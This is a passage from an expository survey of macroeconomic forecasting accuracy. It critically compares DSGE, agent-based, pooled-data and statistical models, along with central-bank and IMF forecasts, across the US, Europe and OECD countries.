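The staff's error starts low and levels off within about a year, as is usual, while the model's error starts high and falls. The model forecast a given quarter better from data three quarters old than from data one quarter old, which can't happen if a forecaster uses new information well. Edge and Gürkaynak's slope of 0.37 for the first quarter fits this, because it means the model overreacted to the latest data. Further ahead, its forecasts return towards steady growth, a forecast that was hard to beat in these years. That probably explains much of the model's good record at medium horizons.

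With 20-year windows, the autoregression won in the first quarter, when the DSGE model's error was 6% larger. Gürkaynak and colleagues repeated the test using all past data at each date, which helped the autoregression. The DSGE model was then 18% worse at one quarter, 3% worse at two and level at three. The DSGE model led by 3% at four quarters and by about 11% at eight.

Of the four models Wolters tested, only Smets–Wouters was more accurate than a univariate autoregression, and only at horizons of four quarters or more. EDO was about as accurate as the autoregression, and the two small models were less accurate. None of the 11 statistical methods that Faust and Wright had tested on the same data beat the autoregression.

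The autoregression clearly forecast inflation better than the DSGE model. Three to five quarters ahead, its error was 15–20% lower, a statistically significant difference. Its lead for GDP was less stable. In the tests on seven-year windows, it forecast GDP better than the DSGE model at short horizons in the 1990s, but by the mid-2000s the DSGE model was ahead.

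## The same contest in many countries

Tests on the United States and the euro area cover two economies and a handful of recessions, so a single episode can decide which model wins. Repeating the contest in many countries gives more evidence and shows whether a model built for one economy works in others.

Wiese and colleagues ran the largest contest of this kind. Their agent-based model covers the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. We call it the Oxford model because most of its builders work at the University of Oxford. They compared it with the IIASA model and an AR(1), forecasting from 20 starting quarters in every country. This gives 760 forecasts at each horizon from one quarter to three years.

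### Calibrating seven parameters

Three of the Oxford model's seven calibrated parameters are on/off switches. They determine whether a firm adjusts its demand forecast for its own recent growth, whether it raises prices when its own demand is strong, and whether it passes on its own rising costs. The other four are numbers between 0 and 1. One sets how much unsold stock a firm aims to hold, and the other three set how far shortages of labour, materials and capital limit its production plans.

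Suppose a firm expects to sell 100 units but has only enough workers to make 90. In the IIASA model, it plans to make 90. In the Oxford model, it plans to make 100 − χ × 10, where χ is the labour parameter. With χ at its 38-country average of 0.54, the plan is 94.6 units, so the firm tries to hire. Wiese and colleagues argue that the IIASA rule holds growth down unrealistically.

There is no formula for the probability of an outcome under given parameter values, so the team estimated the parameters by simulation. They drew up to a million sets of values at random, simulated the economy with each, and recorded the average growth of GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment. They then used neural posterior estimation (NPE), which trains a neural network on these simulations to estimate which parameter values probably produced a given set of averages. Given a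 country's actual averages from 1990 to early 2013, the network returns a range of plausible values. The team also used neural ratio estimation (NRE), which trains a network to estimate how much more probable a set of averages is under particular parameter values than under random ones.

The team repeated the calibration for all eight combinations of the switches and kept the one with the smallest error in nominal GDP growth up to 2013. In all 38 countries, the best combination had every switch off. Firms in the final model therefore ignore their own recent growth and costs, and rely on forecasts, based on past data, for their industry and for prices in general, so much of the GDP forecast is a statistical extrapolation, as in the IIASA model. The team chose the other four parameters to match average growth, so the calibration did not favor values that timed upswings and slumps correctly.

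The team picked these seven parameters from a longer list because they seemed to improve forecasts the most, but doesn't state which years it used to judge that. If it used the test years, the Oxford model benefited from hindsight that its rivals lacked.

### Scoring one simulated path at a time

Poledna and co-authors averaged 500 runs of the IIASA model into one forecast for Austria and scored that forecast. Wiese and colleagues scored each of 1,000 simulated paths separately against actual growth, took the median of the 1,000 RMSEs, and then took the median across countries and starting quarters.

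Scoring single simulated paths penalises a model for random scatter. Suppose a model's average forecast typically misses actual quarterly growth by 0.6 points, and its simulated paths also scatter around that average by 0.6 points, the right amount to represent the model's uncertainty. A typical path then misses by √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.85 points. A model with the same average forecast and no scatter misses by 0.6 points, 29% less, although the two models' average forecasts are equally accurate.

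Taking the median also removes the worst cases, so a model that misses badly in fewer than half of the countries and quarters can have the same score as one that never does. This matters because the three-year forecasts that start in 2017 extend into the 2020 pandemic, and the team describes no separate treatment for them. They cover only four of the 20 starting quarters, so they can have only a small effect on a median, but they would have dominated an ordinary RMSE.

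The table shows the results for GDP. The third column shows what the median would be if the AR(1)'s errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 1.09 points in every quarter.

| Horizon | AR(1)'s median error (points) | Median if errors never grew | IIASA against AR(1) | Oxford (NPE) against AR(1) | Oxford (NRE) against AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.7 | 0.74 | −3% | +41% | +49% |
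| 2 quarters | 0.9 | 0.91 | −5% | +43% | +48% |
| 3 quarters | 1.0 | 0.97 | −8% | +38% | +38% |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.00 | −9% | +43% | +44% |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 1.04 | −12% | +63% | +50% |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 1.06 | −10% | +62% | +50% |

The AR(1)'s median RMSE rises by half between one quarter and three years, but it would rise by about as much if the errors did not grow with the horizon. For a single quarter, a path's RMSE is the size of one miss, and the median miss is about two-thirds of the standard deviation. Over 12 quarters, large and small misses average out, so the median RMSE is close to the standard deviation.

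The IIASA model was slightly less accurate than the AR(1) at every horizon, much as in Austria. It beat the AR(1) by 28–31% on investment but was 12–22% worse on household consumption. The latest version of *BeforeIT.jl* includes a similar test for a variant of the IIASA model in which firms forecast growth rates instead of levels. In four-quarter forecasts from 2010 to 2019, the variant predicted investment better than an autoregression in several EU countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria. The autoregression tended to do better on GDP and inflation in many of them.

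The Oxford model's lead over the AR(1) is hard to take at face value. Three years ahead, its RMSE is 62% lower, which means its mean squared error is 86% lower. Breitung and Knüppel found that professional forecasts of quarterly growth in large economies stop being useful after two or three quarters, and most DSGE models struggle to beat an autoregression by even 15%.

The scoring method could explain much of the gap. The paper describes the AR(1)'s error as a median over 1,000 trajectories, which suggests the team simulated the AR(1) with random shocks too. An AR(1) fitted to data from 1990 onward would have large shocks because those years include the financial crisis, while 2013–19 was calm. For illustration, if the simulated shocks had a standard deviation of 0.9 points and the central forecast missed actual growth by 0.6, a typical path would miss by 1.08 points, about what the table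 shows. A model with the same central forecast and no scatter would score 45% better. If the team instead scored a single AR(1) forecast, scatter would have counted only against the agent-based models, and the Oxford model's gain would be remarkable.

The team may also have fitted the AR(1) to the wrong data. In an Austrian example, the team fitted the model to nominal GDP growth but plotted its forecasts against real GDP. If they did this throughout, the AR(1)'s forecasts of real growth were too high by roughly the rate of inflation.

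### Country by country

The paper's country table covers only nominal GDP growth and compares the Oxford model with the IIASA model, not with the AR(1). In 30 countries, the Oxford model is at least as accurate at every horizon under both calibration methods. In the Czech Republic, Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Japan, Portugal and Turkey, it is less accurate at one or more horizons.

The table below gives the NPE results for some of the countries. The last column shows at how many of the 20 starting quarters the Bayes factor favours the Oxford model.

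| Country | 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years | Bayes factors for Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | +184 | +235 | +277 | 14 |
| Luxembourg | +164 | +155 | +206 | 3 |
| United States | +75 | +121 | +103 | 16 |
| Austria | +30 | +36 | +56 | 15 |
| Norway | +47 | +52 | +27 | 0 |
| Germany | +29 | −10 | +20 | 12 |
| Spain | +40 | −32 | +15 | 18 |
| France | −3 | −35 | −27 | 19 |
| Italy | +13 | −84 | −73 | 15 |
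| Japan | +66 | 0 | −88 | 2 |

Seventeen countries have at least one figure above 100, so the figures can't be percentages of the IIASA model's error. The paper doesn't give the denominator, but it is most likely the Oxford model's error. Figures calculated that way can't fall below −100, and the lowest in the table is −92.

If that is right, Latvia's +277 means that the IIASA model's error was 3.8 times the Oxford model's, which the usual formula would give as a 73% improvement for the Oxford model. Italy's −73 means that the Oxford model's error was 3.7 times the IIASA model's, a gap of almost the same size. If the team instead divided by whichever error was smaller, the Oxford model's error in Italy was only 1.7 times the IIASA model's. Under either reading, the Oxford model was more accurate in Latvia and the IIASA model was more accurate in Italy.

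The IIASA model in this contest was a reduced version of the original, with 18 industries instead of 62. It had one simulated agent for every 10,000 real ones, compared with one for every 1,000 in the Oxford model. Latvia, with about two million people, would have had about 200 simulated inhabitants, and Luxembourg about 60. Simulations this small are noisy, and scoring one path at a time counts the noise as error. That may explain part of the large gains in the smallest countries, but not all, because Iceland is smaller than Luxembourg and its three-year figure is only +67.

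The four largest euro-area economies, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, produce roughly three-quarters of the area's GDP, and all four are among the eight countries where the Oxford model loses at some horizon. A median across countries gives Latvia the same weight as Germany, so it does not reflect the size of each economy. One possible reason for the poor result in Italy is that the model is calibrated to average growth since 1990, and Italian prices and output both rose faster in the 1990s than in the 2010s.

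The calibration method also matters more than it should. NPE and NRE use the same model and data, and differ only in how they estimate the parameters. In Poland, two quarters ahead, the improvement is +182 with NPE and zero with NRE. Two years ahead, it is zero with NPE and +77 with NRE in Spain, and +21 with NPE and −16 with NRE in Germany. Because changing the estimation method can reverse a country's result, that result is weak evidence of how well the model's economics fit the country.

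### Two measures that disagree

Wiese and colleagues also estimated a Bayes factor for each country and starting quarter. They report that about 65% of these favour the Oxford model, but the counts in their table give 478 out of 760, or 63%.

The Bayes factors and the RMSEs often favour different models. In Norway, every Bayes factor favours the IIASA model, but it has the larger error for nominal GDP at every horizon. In France, 19 of the 20 Bayes factors favour the Oxford model, but with NPE it has the larger error at every horizon. In ten countries, most of the Bayes factors favour the IIASA model, but Japan is the only one of them where it also has the smaller error three years ahead.

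The two measures disagree partly because they test different things. The RMSE table covers only nominal GDP and uses the calibrated parameters. The Bayes factor covers the three-year averages of real GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment together, and averages over all possible parameter values. The team points out that some of those values make the simulated economy collapse, which counts against the Oxford model. A model can therefore forecast GDP well and still get a low Bayes factor because it forecasts investment poorly or is too confident.

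The Bayes factors are also estimates. The team trained a neural network on 1,000 simulations to distinguish the two models' output, then computed the Bayes factor from the network's output for the actual data. If the actual averages lie outside the range either model usually produces, the network has to extrapolate and can return a very large ratio with little evidence to support it. In the table, 332 of the 760 factors are above 100 to 1, the level that statisticians conventionally call decisive. With only three years of data per forecast, some of these factors probably overstate the evidence.

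### Testing the claim of significance

The abstract states that the Oxford model beats both rivals by a "highly statistically significant margin", but the paper tests significance only against the IIASA model. It gives neither a p-value nor country-by-country results for the comparison with the AR(1).

The test counts the countries in which each model wins. If two models were equally good, each would win in about 19 of the 38 countries, and the probability of a given model winning in 28 or more by luck would be below 0.5%. The Oxford model wins in 32 to 35 countries, depending on the horizon. The paper also treats all 228 combinations of country and horizon as independent, as well as the 760 Bayes factors.

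These results aren't independent. The three-year RMSE includes the errors from the first quarter, the first year and the first two years, so the six horizons provide far less evidence than six separate tests would. The three-year windows also overlap, as they did in the Austrian test, and fewer than three separate windows fit in the whole period. The countries share shocks too, and 17 of them shared a currency by 2015.

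Even a modest correlation between countries weakens the result. If the models are equally good but wins in any two countries have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the number of wins rises from 3.1 to 8.9, and the chance of 32 or more wins rises from almost nothing to about 7%. With a correlation of 0.1, that chance is about 3%. The Oxford model probably has smaller errors than this version of the IIASA model in most countries, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's test implies.

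### A forecast from a single table

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* uses almost no data, unlike the Oxford model. Its author, Martin Jaraiz, gives an agent-based model one input–output table of trade among 64 industries for a country and year. About 2,000 simulated workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms that run out of money close. Once the simulated economy matches the table, it runs freely for 12 months, and its growth over that time is the forecast for the next year. The only other country-specific inputs are the size of the workforce and an estimate of normal unemployment.

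Jaraiz made forecasts for each year from 2011 to 2019 in four countries and reports the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss. For Austria, the error was 0.42 points in five years that he classes as normal, about the same as for the best professional forecasters, and 1.22 points over all nine years.

The paper's naive rule, a forecast of 2% growth every year, had an error of 0.54 in Austria's normal years. The table applies the same rule to all years and countries.

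| Country | Model, all nine years | Always 2%, all nine years | Model, selected years | Always 2%, selected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.22 | about 0.95 | 0.42 (5 years) | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.80 (7 years) | 0.73 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.95 | none | none |
| France | 4.47 | 0.78 | 2.76 (7 years) | 0.91 |

The model beats the 2% rule only in Austria's normal years. Jaraiz classified the years after he knew their outcomes, so forecasters cannot use the classification in advance. Austria's normal years exclude 2012–15, when growth was weak, while Sweden's include 2014 and 2015, when growth was strong. The model forecast growth of about 2.5–3.2% in each of Austria's weak years, and any forecaster who always predicts healthy growth will look accurate once the weak years are removed.

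In Germany, the model overstated growth in every year, by 3.7 points on average. In France, it overstated growth by 2.8 points on average, excluding 2017 and 2018, when its errors were +9.3 and −11.7 points. Jaraiz suggests that Germany's dependence on exports explains the German bias, because the model assumes that foreign demand holds up. But France has a similar bias, even though trade is a smaller share of its economy than of Austria's or Switzerland's. When Jaraiz ran Germany together with France, the Netherlands and Britain, the error only fell from 3.68 to 3.66 points.

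A wider trial used the 2010 tables to forecast growth in 2011. The simulation was usable for 33 of 37 countries, eight of them only after changes to how the program handles unusual data. Among the 15 countries with published results, the errors range from almost zero in Australia to 8.3 percentage points in the Czech Republic, with a median of 2.4. Always forecasting 2% would have given a median error of 1.1. Each forecast rests on only two to four runs, which isn't enough. Austria's forecast, for example, was 3.30% with two runs and 2.37% with 12.

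The two methods in this section with the fewest assumptions, one relying on a single table and the other on a single constant, thus gave very different results outside Austria. The paper describes its method as portable because the same program runs for every country, but a program can run for a country without forecasting well there.

### Estimating one model on many countries

Most researchers estimate a separate model for each country, and quarterly data since 1990 provide few observations for each one. Fen and Undavia (2022), in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, instead estimated a single model on data from 50 countries. They evaluated its forecasts from late 2008 to early 2020.

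The table gives the RMSE for US growth in percentage points, apparently at an annual rate. The AR(2) is an autoregression with two lags. The last column is for a program that tries many machine-learning methods and picks the best.

| Quarters ahead | AR(2), US data | AR(2), 50 countries | Smets–Wouters, US data | Machine learning, 50 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.79 | 1.97 |
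| 2 | 2.88 | 2.62 | 2.95 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 2.67 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.61 |

With US data alone, the Smets–Wouters model beats the AR(2) from the third quarter onwards. When the AR(2) is estimated on data from all 50 countries, it beats the Smets–Wouters model for the first four quarters and ties with it at the fifth. A structural model can therefore beat a simple benchmark because there is too little data to estimate the benchmark well.

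Pooling also helped the Smets–Wouters model. Estimating it on data from 27 countries instead of the United States alone cut its error by 24% on average. But Fen and Undavia estimated both versions without the prior ranges that Smets and Wouters used. Neither was as accurate as the original, so they left both out of their final ranking.

The most useful test estimates each model without data from the country being forecast. For the average country, an AR(2) estimated on its own history had an RMSE of 5.22 one quarter ahead, compared with 5.07 when estimated only on the other countries and 4.88 when estimated on all of them. A VAR with four lags improved much more, from 7.90 with domestic data to 4.70 with only foreign data. Foreign data gave lower errors than domestic data in both models, which suggests that the errors from estimating on a short history are larger than the real differences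 between countries.

Pesaran and Smith objected in 1995 that a pooled coefficient is an average across countries and may describe none of them. This matters most when economists want to interpret the coefficient, for example as the response of Swedish wages to unemployment. For forecasting, a slightly biased but precise estimate can be better than an unbiased but very imprecise one.

### Central banks' models in Sweden and New Zealand

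Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has used a DSGE model called Ramses since 2005. *Real-Time Forecasting for Monetary Policy Analysis* (Iversen, Laséen and colleagues, 2016) evaluates the forecasts that staff gave the bank's board before its decisions from 2007 to 2013. These forecasts are stronger evidence than a backtest, because the forecasters could not have known the outcome. The study compares Ramses with a BVAR and with the Riksbank's published forecasts, which add the staff's judgement.

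For GDP growth, the ranking of the published forecasts, Ramses and the BVAR changed with the period and the horizon, and none was consistently best. For inflation and the interest rate, the BVAR was clearly the most accurate of the three. The published forecasts and Ramses repeatedly predicted that inflation would return to target, and that interest rates would rise, sooner than they did.

The Riksbank nevertheless kept its published inflation and interest-rate forecasts closer to Ramses than to the BVAR. Iversen and colleagues think this is because economists can use a DSGE model to explain a forecast. For GDP, the published forecasts were close to an average of the two models' forecasts.

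For New Zealand, Lees, Matheson and Smith's *Open economy DSGE-VAR forecasting and policy analysis* found that a DSGE model and a DSGE-VAR were both competitive with the central bank's official forecasts and sometimes better. A DSGE-VAR is a VAR whose coefficients are pulled towards the values that a DSGE model implies. The published version, *Open economy forecasting with a DSGE-VAR* (2011), adds that a BVAR with a standard statistical starting assumption generally beat both the DSGE-VAR and the central bank. Neither finding is specific to GDP.

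As in the United States, the ranking therefore depended on whether the comparison included a good statistical model. Beating a central bank's official forecasts is less impressive when a BVAR with no economic theory also beats them.

### What differences between countries can reveal

Testing a model in many countries is a good way to see whether it suits only the economy it was built for. The IIASA model holds up reasonably well. It was roughly level with the AR(1) in Austria and only slightly worse across 38 countries. The input–output model's good results in Austria's normal years don't carry over to Germany or France.

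One country's result is a weaker sign of how reliable the model is there, because some of the spread between countries would appear even if the model were equally good everywhere. If two models were equally accurate in all countries, and each made eight independent errors per country, one model's RMSE would still be more than 1.85 times the other's in one country in ten. Real models miss many of the same shocks, which makes such gaps less common, but a seven-year test probably supplies fewer than eight independent errors, which makes them more common.

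Checking whether a country's result persists can help separate luck from a lasting feature of that country. The Oxford model's Bayes factors cover 20 starting quarters, so they allow a rough check.

| Country | Starts in 2013–15 favouring Oxford (of 12) | Starts in 2016–17 favouring Oxford (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11 | 1 |
| Sweden | 12 | 1 |
| Costa Rica | 12 | 1 |
| Chile | 0 | 7 |
| South Korea | 12 | 8 |
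| Norway | 0 | 0 |

In Germany, Sweden, Costa Rica and Chile, the winner changed within about three years. Someone who chose a model for Sweden based on the 2013–2015 results would have chosen the one that then did worse. The results for South Korea and Norway are steadier, but these windows overlap so much that even a long run of wins may reflect one or two events.

In small economies where growth swings widely, a percentage improvement can come from avoiding a few absurd forecasts, such as a noisy simulation of 200 people might produce. In Ireland, by contrast, an unpredictable jump may have held the improvement down. Irish GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, when multinational companies moved assets there, and no model of households and firms could have predicted that. Both agent-based models presumably missed it by about the same amount, which would help explain why the Oxford model's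 improvement in Ireland was modest (+25 at three years).

Poor data can also make a model look poor. The input–output model still fails to run for Latvia, Luxembourg, Ireland and Greece because of odd entries in their tables. The Oxford model takes its household data from a European survey, so it has no equally direct source for Mexico or Japan. Yet better data didn't guarantee better forecasts, since six of the eight countries where the Oxford model lost at some horizon are in the EU. Italy was one of its worst cases. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) describes a model made for Italy, and economists could test whether it does better there.

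Adding countries doesn't add recessions if the countries all go through the same years. The 38-country test covers the recovery after the euro crisis and reaches the pandemic only at the end, where using the median hides its effect. The Oxford model does better at all 20 starting quarters for both the United Kingdom and South Korea, but neither result shows how it would do in a recession. *A global long-run quarterly GDP database* (Auer, 2026) makes a longer test easier to run by bringing together quarterly growth for 148 economies between 1947 and 2026. The records average 37 years per economy, long enough in many countries to include several recessions that didn't happen everywhere at once.

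## Forecasts published in advance

Most of the comparisons so far were backtests, in which the researchers chose their models knowing what had happened in the test years. Forecasters who publish in advance don't know the outcome and can't quietly drop a forecast later.

Published forecasts have a different weakness because they seldom come from a model alone. Economists adjust the results by hand, replace the model's estimate of the current quarter with their own, and assume a path for interest rates. The model also changes over the years. A good record therefore reflects a whole team's work, and finding out how much the model contributed takes further tests.

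### Autoregressions against the large US models

Comparisons of theory-based models with simple forecasting rules go back to 1972, when Charles Nelson tested the FRB–MIT–Penn model against ARIMA models. The FRB–MIT–Penn model was a large system of equations that the Federal Reserve had built with two universities, and ARIMA models are autoregressions that also use recent forecast errors. The large model fitted the estimation period better, but the ARIMA models were more accurate in the quarters that followed.

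Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, ran a broader test. He re-estimated seven large models on data for 1949–60, forecast one quarter ahead through 1965, and found that they were not in general more accurate than autoregressions. Both tests were backtests that gave the large models the actual future values of variables they didn't forecast, such as government spending, which should have favoured these models.

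Model builders objected that nobody used the models this way. Howrey, Klein and McCarthy argued in 1974 that mechanically re-estimating a model leaves out the adjustments practitioners make, and that an autoregression is hardest to beat one quarter ahead.

*An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models* (Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues, 1972) examined forecasts that model teams had actually issued. These were better than the forecasts the equations gave without the teams' adjustments. Surprisingly, replacing the teams' guesses about government spending and similar inputs with the true values didn't make the issued forecasts more accurate. A likely reason is that the forecasters had chosen their guesses and adjustments together to arrive at a GNP figure they believed, so correcting the guesses alone moved the forecast away from that figure. (GNP, the headline measure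 at the time, is GDP plus net income from abroad.)

From the 1970s, Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tracked the accuracy of forecasts that commercial services sold to businesses. In 1980 Robert Litterman, at the Minneapolis Fed, began issuing forecasts from a small Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) without adjusting them. Litterman (1986) reported in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that after five years these forecasts had been as accurate on average as those of the best-known services. *VAR Priors* identifies those services as DRI, Wharton Econometrics and Chase Econometrics, all of which adjusted their large models by hand.

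McNees's own comparison ranked the BVAR among the most accurate forecasters of real GNP, especially at longer horizons, and among the least accurate for inflation. The long-horizon result rests on very few events, because the five-year period had only two non-overlapping eight-quarter windows and included one deep recession and one strong recovery.

Litterman's BVAR may have forecast GNP well partly because its prior assumed constant average growth (a random walk with drift in the level). Some later BVARs assumed a random walk in growth, which hurt their forecasts.

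### The New York Fed's record after 2008

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have made forecasts with a DSGE model for almost every meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, since the end of 2010. They have published them on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, since 2014. *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast* (2026) raised the growth forecast for 2026 because of stronger investment.

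*DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018) compares model forecasts made from March 2011 to March 2016 with the average Blue Chip forecast, the median of the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), and the median projection of FOMC participants. Each outside forecast is matched with the latest model forecast made before it, so any advantage in information went to the outside forecasters.

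| Rival | Horizon | Forecasts compared | DSGE model's GDP growth forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Chip average | 1–6 quarters | 19 | Almost the same accuracy |
| Blue Chip average | 7 and 8 quarters | 15 and 8 | Almost the same accuracy |
| SPF median | 2–6 quarters | 15 | Similar accuracy |
| FOMC median | Current year | 20 | Slightly worse |
| FOMC median | Next year | 20 | Clearly better |
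| FOMC median | Third year | 16 | Clearly better |
| FOMC median | Fourth year | 6 | Clearly better |

The Blue Chip and SPF figures combine many forecasts, and a combined forecast is usually more accurate than the individual ones, so matching them is a good result for a single model. The model's advantage over the FOMC comes mainly from one episode. Early in 2011 the committee's participants projected a fairly quick recovery from the Great Recession, with growth above 4%, while the model forecast a very slow one. Growth stayed close to the model's forecasts through 2013. By 2015 the two sets of forecasts were nearly the same. The six fourth-year comparisons cover at most three target years, so they add little independent evidence.

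The New York Fed's model forecast a slow recovery because it contained financial frictions. The bank's economists had added these in 2010, after the crisis but before the recovery, so the forecasts from 2011 were a fair test of the change. Cai and colleagues then re-ran the Smets–Wouters model with and without the frictions to measure their effect.

In the estimates with frictions, financial shocks caused almost all of the recession, mostly through a jump in the extra return that investors demand for taking risks. Such a shock holds growth down for nearly 12 quarters in this version, so GDP starts to recover only after three years. In the estimates without frictions, other shocks that fade quickly caused much of the recession, and growth rebounds within a few quarters. When the rebound didn't arrive, this version treated each miss as another temporary shock and again forecast a reversal.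 These forecast reversals added up, and by January 2012 the version without frictions was forecasting very high growth.

A model that always forecast weak recoveries would also have looked good after 2011. To test for this, Cai and colleagues gave the version with frictions the data available in April 1982, at the bottom of an earlier deep recession. It forecast a fast recovery, which is roughly what happened, because in its estimates that recession was due to monetary policy and other short-lived shocks. They estimated the parameters on data up to 2016, so the test used hindsight.

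The re-runs also show how much of the live record came from outside the model:

- The New York Fed's staff supplied the estimate of the current quarter. Without such an estimate, the model's growth forecast for that quarter was much worse than the Blue Chip average, but its forecasts from the second quarter onwards hardly changed. For inflation, the benefit lasted about four quarters.
- Feeding in outsiders' expectations of interest rates, as the team did while rates were near zero, barely affected the growth forecasts of the version with frictions. It made the version without them worse, because in that version a promise of low rates stimulates the economy far too much.

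Cai and colleagues also ran simple benchmarks over the same years, using real-time data. From one to eight quarters ahead, an AR(2) and a forecast of average past growth both predicted GDP about as accurately as the model with frictions. The Blue Chip average didn't beat these benchmarks either.

The model foresaw a historically slow recovery but only tied with the average-growth forecast, partly because the benchmarks were scored on single quarters. If unpredictable quarterly movements have a standard deviation of 0.45 points and the average-growth forecast is 0.2 points too high every quarter, its RMSE is √(0.45² + 0.2²) = 0.49, only 9% above that of an unbiased forecast. For growth over four quarters, the unpredictable part is about 0.9 and the bias is 0.8, so the RMSE is 1.20, or 34% above that of an unbiased forecast. Quarterly noise therefore hides a bias that would matter a great deal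 to someone planning a budget. This also helps explain why the model's lead over the FOMC, which the study measured on four-quarter growth, looks so much larger.

Later versions of the model use more data, including productivity and long-term bond yields. In the re-runs, they forecast growth slightly less accurately than the simpler version in the near and medium term, and slightly more accurately from the seventh quarter on.

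### The same model after the pandemic

Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The New York Fed DSGE Model*, extended the record to 2023. They left out the second and third quarters of 2020, when a forecast's accuracy depended heavily on when it was made. A Blue Chip forecast from early April 2020 already took account of the lockdowns, while the model forecast they had to compare it with was from late January.

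Before the pandemic, the model's growth forecasts were about as accurate as private forecasts. From late 2020, errors at least doubled for both, except at very short horizons. The model also became less accurate than private forecasters at long horizons, partly because of forecasts made during the pandemic.

The model's forecasting record in this period was mixed. In December 2021 professional forecasters and the FOMC expected strong growth in 2022, as activity returned to its pre-pandemic trend. The model forecast lower growth because it treated the boost from monetary policy as temporary, and its forecast was more accurate. In June 2022 the model forecast that economic activity would fall as interest rates rose, but it did not. Del Negro and colleagues attribute the economy's resilience partly to productivity but mainly to financial conditions that stayed easier than the model had predicted.

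The team had to keep changing the model. In spring 2020 it added temporary shocks to represent the pandemic and published three scenarios for how long the effects would last. Later that year it replaced the estimated interest-rate rule with one that matched the Federal Reserve's new policy framework. A backtest run today could include both changes from the start, which would make the model look better suited to 2020 than it was.

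### Official forecasts, from this year to five years ahead

The IMF publishes growth forecasts up to five years ahead, while most central banks stop at two or three. These forecasts are for whole years, so carry-over makes the current year much easier to forecast than the next.

The Federal Reserve publishes the average size of past errors beside its projections. For growth over the four quarters of a year, the average error is around 2 percentage points for next year and the year after, and clearly smaller only for the year in progress. The error therefore levels off quickly as the horizon lengthens, as it does for quarterly growth. In Austria, Fortin and colleagues found that forecasts improved as the year approached and had no systematic bias at horizons under a year. They also found no systematic difference in accuracy between the country's two leading institutes.

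Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, checked whether each G7 central bank's main forecast report quantified the uncertainty of its forecasts. The reports from Canada, France and Germany didn't, and Japan's did so only in part.

Becker and colleagues then built their own ranges for all seven countries, using only the IMF's forecasts and its past errors. For an 80% range, for example, the method looks at the IMF's errors in earlier years at the same horizon, ignoring their signs, and finds the size that 80% of them stayed within. The range is the current forecast plus or minus that number. If the range at a longer horizon is narrower than at a shorter one, the method averages the two.

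Suppose the last ten errors were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 6.0 points, with the 6.0 from the pandemic. The eighth smallest is 1.4, so the 80% range is the forecast plus or minus 1.4 points. The RMSE is 2.1, but it would be 1.0 without the pandemic year. The Federal Reserve bases its ranges on the RMSE, so one such year can double their width.

To compare these ranges with others, the study uses the interval score, where lower is better:

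interval score = width of the range + (2 / (1 − coverage)) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

The score for an 80% range is its width plus 10 times the distance by which growth falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If growth comes out at −1%, a range from 0% to 3% scores 3 + 10 × 1 = 13, and a range from −1.5% to 4.5% scores 6. In a normal year, with growth inside both ranges, the narrower range would have scored better.

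The IMF-based ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should, and scored at least as well as more complex time-series models, including autoregressions and BVARs. This doesn't show that the IMF's central forecasts alone were better, since a range can also score well by having the right width. The IMF's economists also see monthly data, surveys and policy announcements that a quarterly time-series model leaves out, but this advantage, like that of the Federal Reserve's staff, matters mainly at short horizons.

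The symmetric ranges imply that the IMF's forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, which is doubtful at the longest horizons. In *Growth: Now and Forever?* (2014), Giang Ho and Paolo Mauro compared the IMF's forecasts with outcomes and found that the forecasts were too optimistic, increasingly so at longer horizons. They also found that forecasters tend to predict continued fast growth for countries that have recently grown fast.

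Past growth predicts future growth poorly at that horizon. Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers showed in 1993 that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next is only 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose a country has grown by 8% a year for a decade, the average country has grown by 3%, and the spread of growth rates is the same in both decades. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the best forecast for the next decade is 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5%. A forecast of a slight slowdown to 7% would be 2.5 points higher.

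Forecasts of world growth were also slow to adjust. In 2011 the IMF forecast growth of 4.6% five years ahead, after a decade-long boom in China and other emerging economies. Growth in 2016 was a little over 3%. The IMF gradually lowered its five-year-ahead forecast to 3.0% by 2023.

Assumptions about policy and financial markets can also make official forecasts err in the same direction for years. In 2014, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed its forecasts for the financial crisis and its aftermath and found that it had repeatedly overestimated growth, partly because it assumed in each round that the euro crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth was weaker than forecast in the countries where borrowing costs stayed higher than assumed. Each FOMC participant assumes that interest rates will follow the path they think best, which may not be the path the committee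 chooses.

The Czech National Bank reviews the causes of its forecast errors every year. Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková (2026), in *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts*, describe the review as a check on g3+, the bank's DSGE model, and on the adjustments its experts make outside the model. Readers can't tell from a published error alone whether the model or the adjustments were at fault.

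### Missed recessions

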